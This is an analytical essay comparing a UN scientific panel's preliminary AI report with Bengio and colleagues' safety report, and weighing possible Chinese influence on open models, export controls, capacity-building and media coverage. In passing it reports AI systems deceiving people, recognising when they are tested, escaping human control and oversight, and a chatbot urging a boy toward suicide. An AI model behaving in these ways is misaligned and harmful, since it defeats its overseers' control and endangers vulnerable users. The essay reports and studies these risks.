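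Part of this difference comes from definitions. The Safety Report reserved "loss of control" for cases in which nobody has a clear way to regain control, while the Panel used it for one or more agents escaping control, which can be a much smaller event. The Panel could also draw on six more months of research, since the Safety Report covers evidence published before December 2025. The Panel also had less space to discuss doubts. It wrote that deception is "increasingly observed in practice" but cited a survey from 2024, which cannot show what has increased since.

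The members' later brief on the Hugging Face break-in was even firmer. A weak passage on loss of control would have been a reason to suspect that a government or company had interfered. The strong passage is little evidence for or against influence by Beijing, because Chinese officials also say that AI must remain under human control.

### Open-weight models

A Chinese commercial interest is easiest to identify in the Panel's discussion of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Panel called open-source AI a critical pillar of modern technology and wrote that Chinese developers had given it "a powerful impetus", naming Qwen and two DeepSeek models. It also saw an advantage for national sovereignty, because a country can keep sensitive data at home and the developer cannot withdraw the model.

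The members were equally firm about the dangers of open models. In a table comparing ways to release a model, they rated the developer's ability to prevent misuse as "almost none" once the weights are public. Offenders can adapt open models to produce child sexual abuse material, and users can tune even small ones to be as persuasive as the best systems. The members considered it important to close the safety gap between open and closed models before open models can threaten national infrastructure.

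Bengio and colleagues weighed the benefits and risks of open weights much as the Panel did. They wrote that open weights help researchers and poorer communities, but that developers cannot recall them and users can remove their safeguards more easily. They too named DeepSeek and Alibaba and called Chinese developers particularly important providers. The Panel's mention of these companies is therefore not a sign of influence.

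The Safety Report has more detail on managing the danger. It discusses "marginal risk", or how much a release adds to the risk from existing models and technologies, and warns that small additions can accumulate. It also cites research in which removing harmful material from the training data protected against later tampering ten times better than defences added after training. The Panel's account has less on safeguards, but it covers the subject in about a page.

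One omission does help Chinese developers. The Panel never connected its finding on state media to open-weight models. A ministry that adopts a foreign open-weight model can keep its data at home and still inherit any political slant the model learned. Commercial models in general gave more favourable answers in Chinese, so the problem is not confined to Chinese models. Different working groups probably wrote the two passages, and they may not have had time to connect them because the report was rushed.

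### Export controls and capacity-building

The members did not mention export controls, whether American limits on chips or Chinese limits on minerals. They came closest when they wrote that wider access to computing power would reduce "the coercive power of withdrawing compute support". A Chinese diplomat could quote this against Washington, but the members named no government, and the remark would also apply to a country that relied on Chinese data centres. They also wrote that researchers have paid too little attention to the geopolitics of critical minerals, a trade in which China has great power.

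The report does not mention export controls on chips, which Chinese officials often attack. A government steering the text on Beijing's behalf would be unlikely to leave them out, so the omission better fits a panel that avoided disputes between large states. The Safety Report is again a poor comparison, because trade policy is marginal to its subject.

The same caution may explain why the report places the chip designer Nvidia in the United States but the manufacturer TSMC "in East Asia", which avoids the word Taiwan. The wording probably reflects UN practice, since UN bodies do not treat Taiwan as a country. The report also places the Dutch company ASML "in Europe", so the members may simply have preferred regions.

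The report's text on capacity-building comes closest to China's requests. The Panel argued that countries need their own computing power, skilled people and testing institutions to influence how AI develops. It mentioned several possible remedies, including regional training programmes, credits for computing time, national safety institutes and Guterres's proposed Global Fund on AI. It qualified most of these with words such as "may help".

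The members also wrote that AI systems mainly reflect assumptions from the English-speaking world and the global North, which can marginalise most of the world's population. Less than two weeks before publication, China's delegate had asked the Panel to protect "the diversity of civilizations". But several members study under-represented languages, and the evidence for this bias is strong regardless of China's position.

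Many governments besides China wanted this emphasis, and the panel's members did not promote Chinese programmes. They left out WAICO and listed Shanghai's World AI Conference only as one of about a dozen venues they called "thematic, partial and ad hoc".

Bengio and colleagues treated the divide mostly as background. They noted that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

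The most political sentence in the Panel's text is about the UN. The members wrote that they proceed "from the premise" that the UN is the foremost global forum on risks of this scale, and they gave no evidence for this. Washington rejects the premise, which matches China's position that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance. The most likely explanation is that the General Assembly created the Panel, and that the Panel took the idea from the UN advisory body that had proposed creating it.

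### Washington and the AI companies

The Panel wrote more bluntly about American dominance than about the American government's actions. It gave the American share of computing power in its executive summary, and called a UN platform a promising place for developers, governments and scientists to meet regularly. It also warned that competition between companies and between countries could cause a race to the bottom on safety. That warning is unwelcome in Washington, where officials want to win the competition, and it resembles the Chinese foreign ministry's complaint about "vicious competition". But the Safety Report describes similar pressures among developers, so the Panel did not need a Chinese source for the warning.

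Leaving out chip controls suits Washington, but this is weak evidence of American influence, given its opposition to the Panel.

The members were more critical of companies than of any state. They wrote that confidence in AI safety depends largely on "developer goodwill", because companies set their own danger thresholds and no outsider verifies them. They judged that companies with closed models had the best available ability to prevent misuse, "but currently insufficient". They also wrote that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems, which comes close to a recommendation. Bengio and colleagues described company safety policies more neutrally, reporting that 12 companies had published or updated them in 2025 and that most measures were voluntary.

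Companies still benefited from the report's habit of leaving out names. The report names Anthropic when it describes how the company's Mythos model and similar systems found old flaws in widely used software, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Much of that account relies on Anthropic's own publications. The report also describes a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after a chatbot urged him to "come home", but it doesn't name the chatbot or its maker in the main text. The maker was in litigation, which is a good reason for caution, but readers have to search the footnotes to find out which company it was.

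### How Chinese media and scholars presented the report

Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) closely followed the UN's press release. The article listed all seven domains, including "human rights, information and democracy", but reported no findings on surveillance, computing power or open models. China Daily carried the same text.

Xinhua kept the most alarming quotation, Bengio's statement that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. It also included his reference to growing evidence of deceptive behaviour and Ressa's warning that humanity will miss the gains from AI if it stays on its present course.

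Xinhua's story left out a statement closer to Beijing's usual theme of development. In what appears to be the same press release, the United Nations quoted Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the Panel's secretariat, as saying that AI "will not close divides by itself" and can leave communities dependent on systems built without them in mind. Xinhua's editors would probably have used this quotation if they had wanted to emphasize development. They more likely kept the two co-chairs and the Secretary-General and cut the rest for length. *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, went further than Xinhua's story by listing some details from the report.

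Fudan University published a much longer commentary on 6 July. It conveys the Panel's concern about advanced AI, covering deception, models that recognise when they are being tested, the failure of human oversight and loss of control. It also repeats the warnings about weakened democratic discussion and threats to privacy. It does not mention surveillance, the study of state media or the risk of authoritarianism.

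The commentary is also selective about concentration. It reports that the United States has about three-quarters of the top computing power and produced 59 notable models, more than half the world total. It omits China's 15% share of that computing power and its 35 notable models. The omission would leave a reader thinking that concentration was mainly an American problem, although the two countries together produced 88% of the notable models. The commentary does mention the Panel's recognition of Chinese open-source models twice, and it adds that open models need stronger safeguards.

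The Fudan writers praised the Panel for placing the global South at the centre of AI governance and wrote that the two Chinese members had helped to represent its perspective. They noted that the listed donors were three developed countries and a foundation, and argued that support from rich countries should also bring shared ownership. They listed export controls on chips and critical minerals among the subjects that needed more study. This is the closest thing to a Chinese complaint about the report's content, and it comes from scholars, not officials. It suggests that the Panel left out something Chinese experts wanted.

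### What a reading of the text cannot detect

The members published the report less than five months after their appointment and wrote much of it as short bullet points, so many omissions have an innocent explanation. They may have cut a Chinese example from a sentence on media control because someone objected, because they avoided naming states, or because they lacked space.

The Panel has not published earlier drafts of the report, though they could help to distinguish between these explanations. If a draft had named China and the final text did not, the change would at least need explaining, and if no draft had named China, pressure during editing would be unlikely. Even a full set of drafts would not show which subjects a member had decided not to raise.

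Whether the report appears to reflect Chinese interests also depends on which topics are examined. Its pages on capacity-building fit China's interests, but they fit those of Kenya and Brazil too. Subjects on which Beijing's interests differ from most other countries', such as surveillance and state media, provide more useful evidence, but the report has only a few sentences on them. Those sentences do not reveal the Chinese members' views either, since no member had to endorse every point.

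Later work has added little on state surveillance or control of information. Published criticism since July has dealt mostly with companies, donors and the Panel's methods. The Panel's suggested subjects for further briefs include the environment, child safety, governance instruments, courts and financial markets. The list is open-ended, but it does not mention surveillance or information control.
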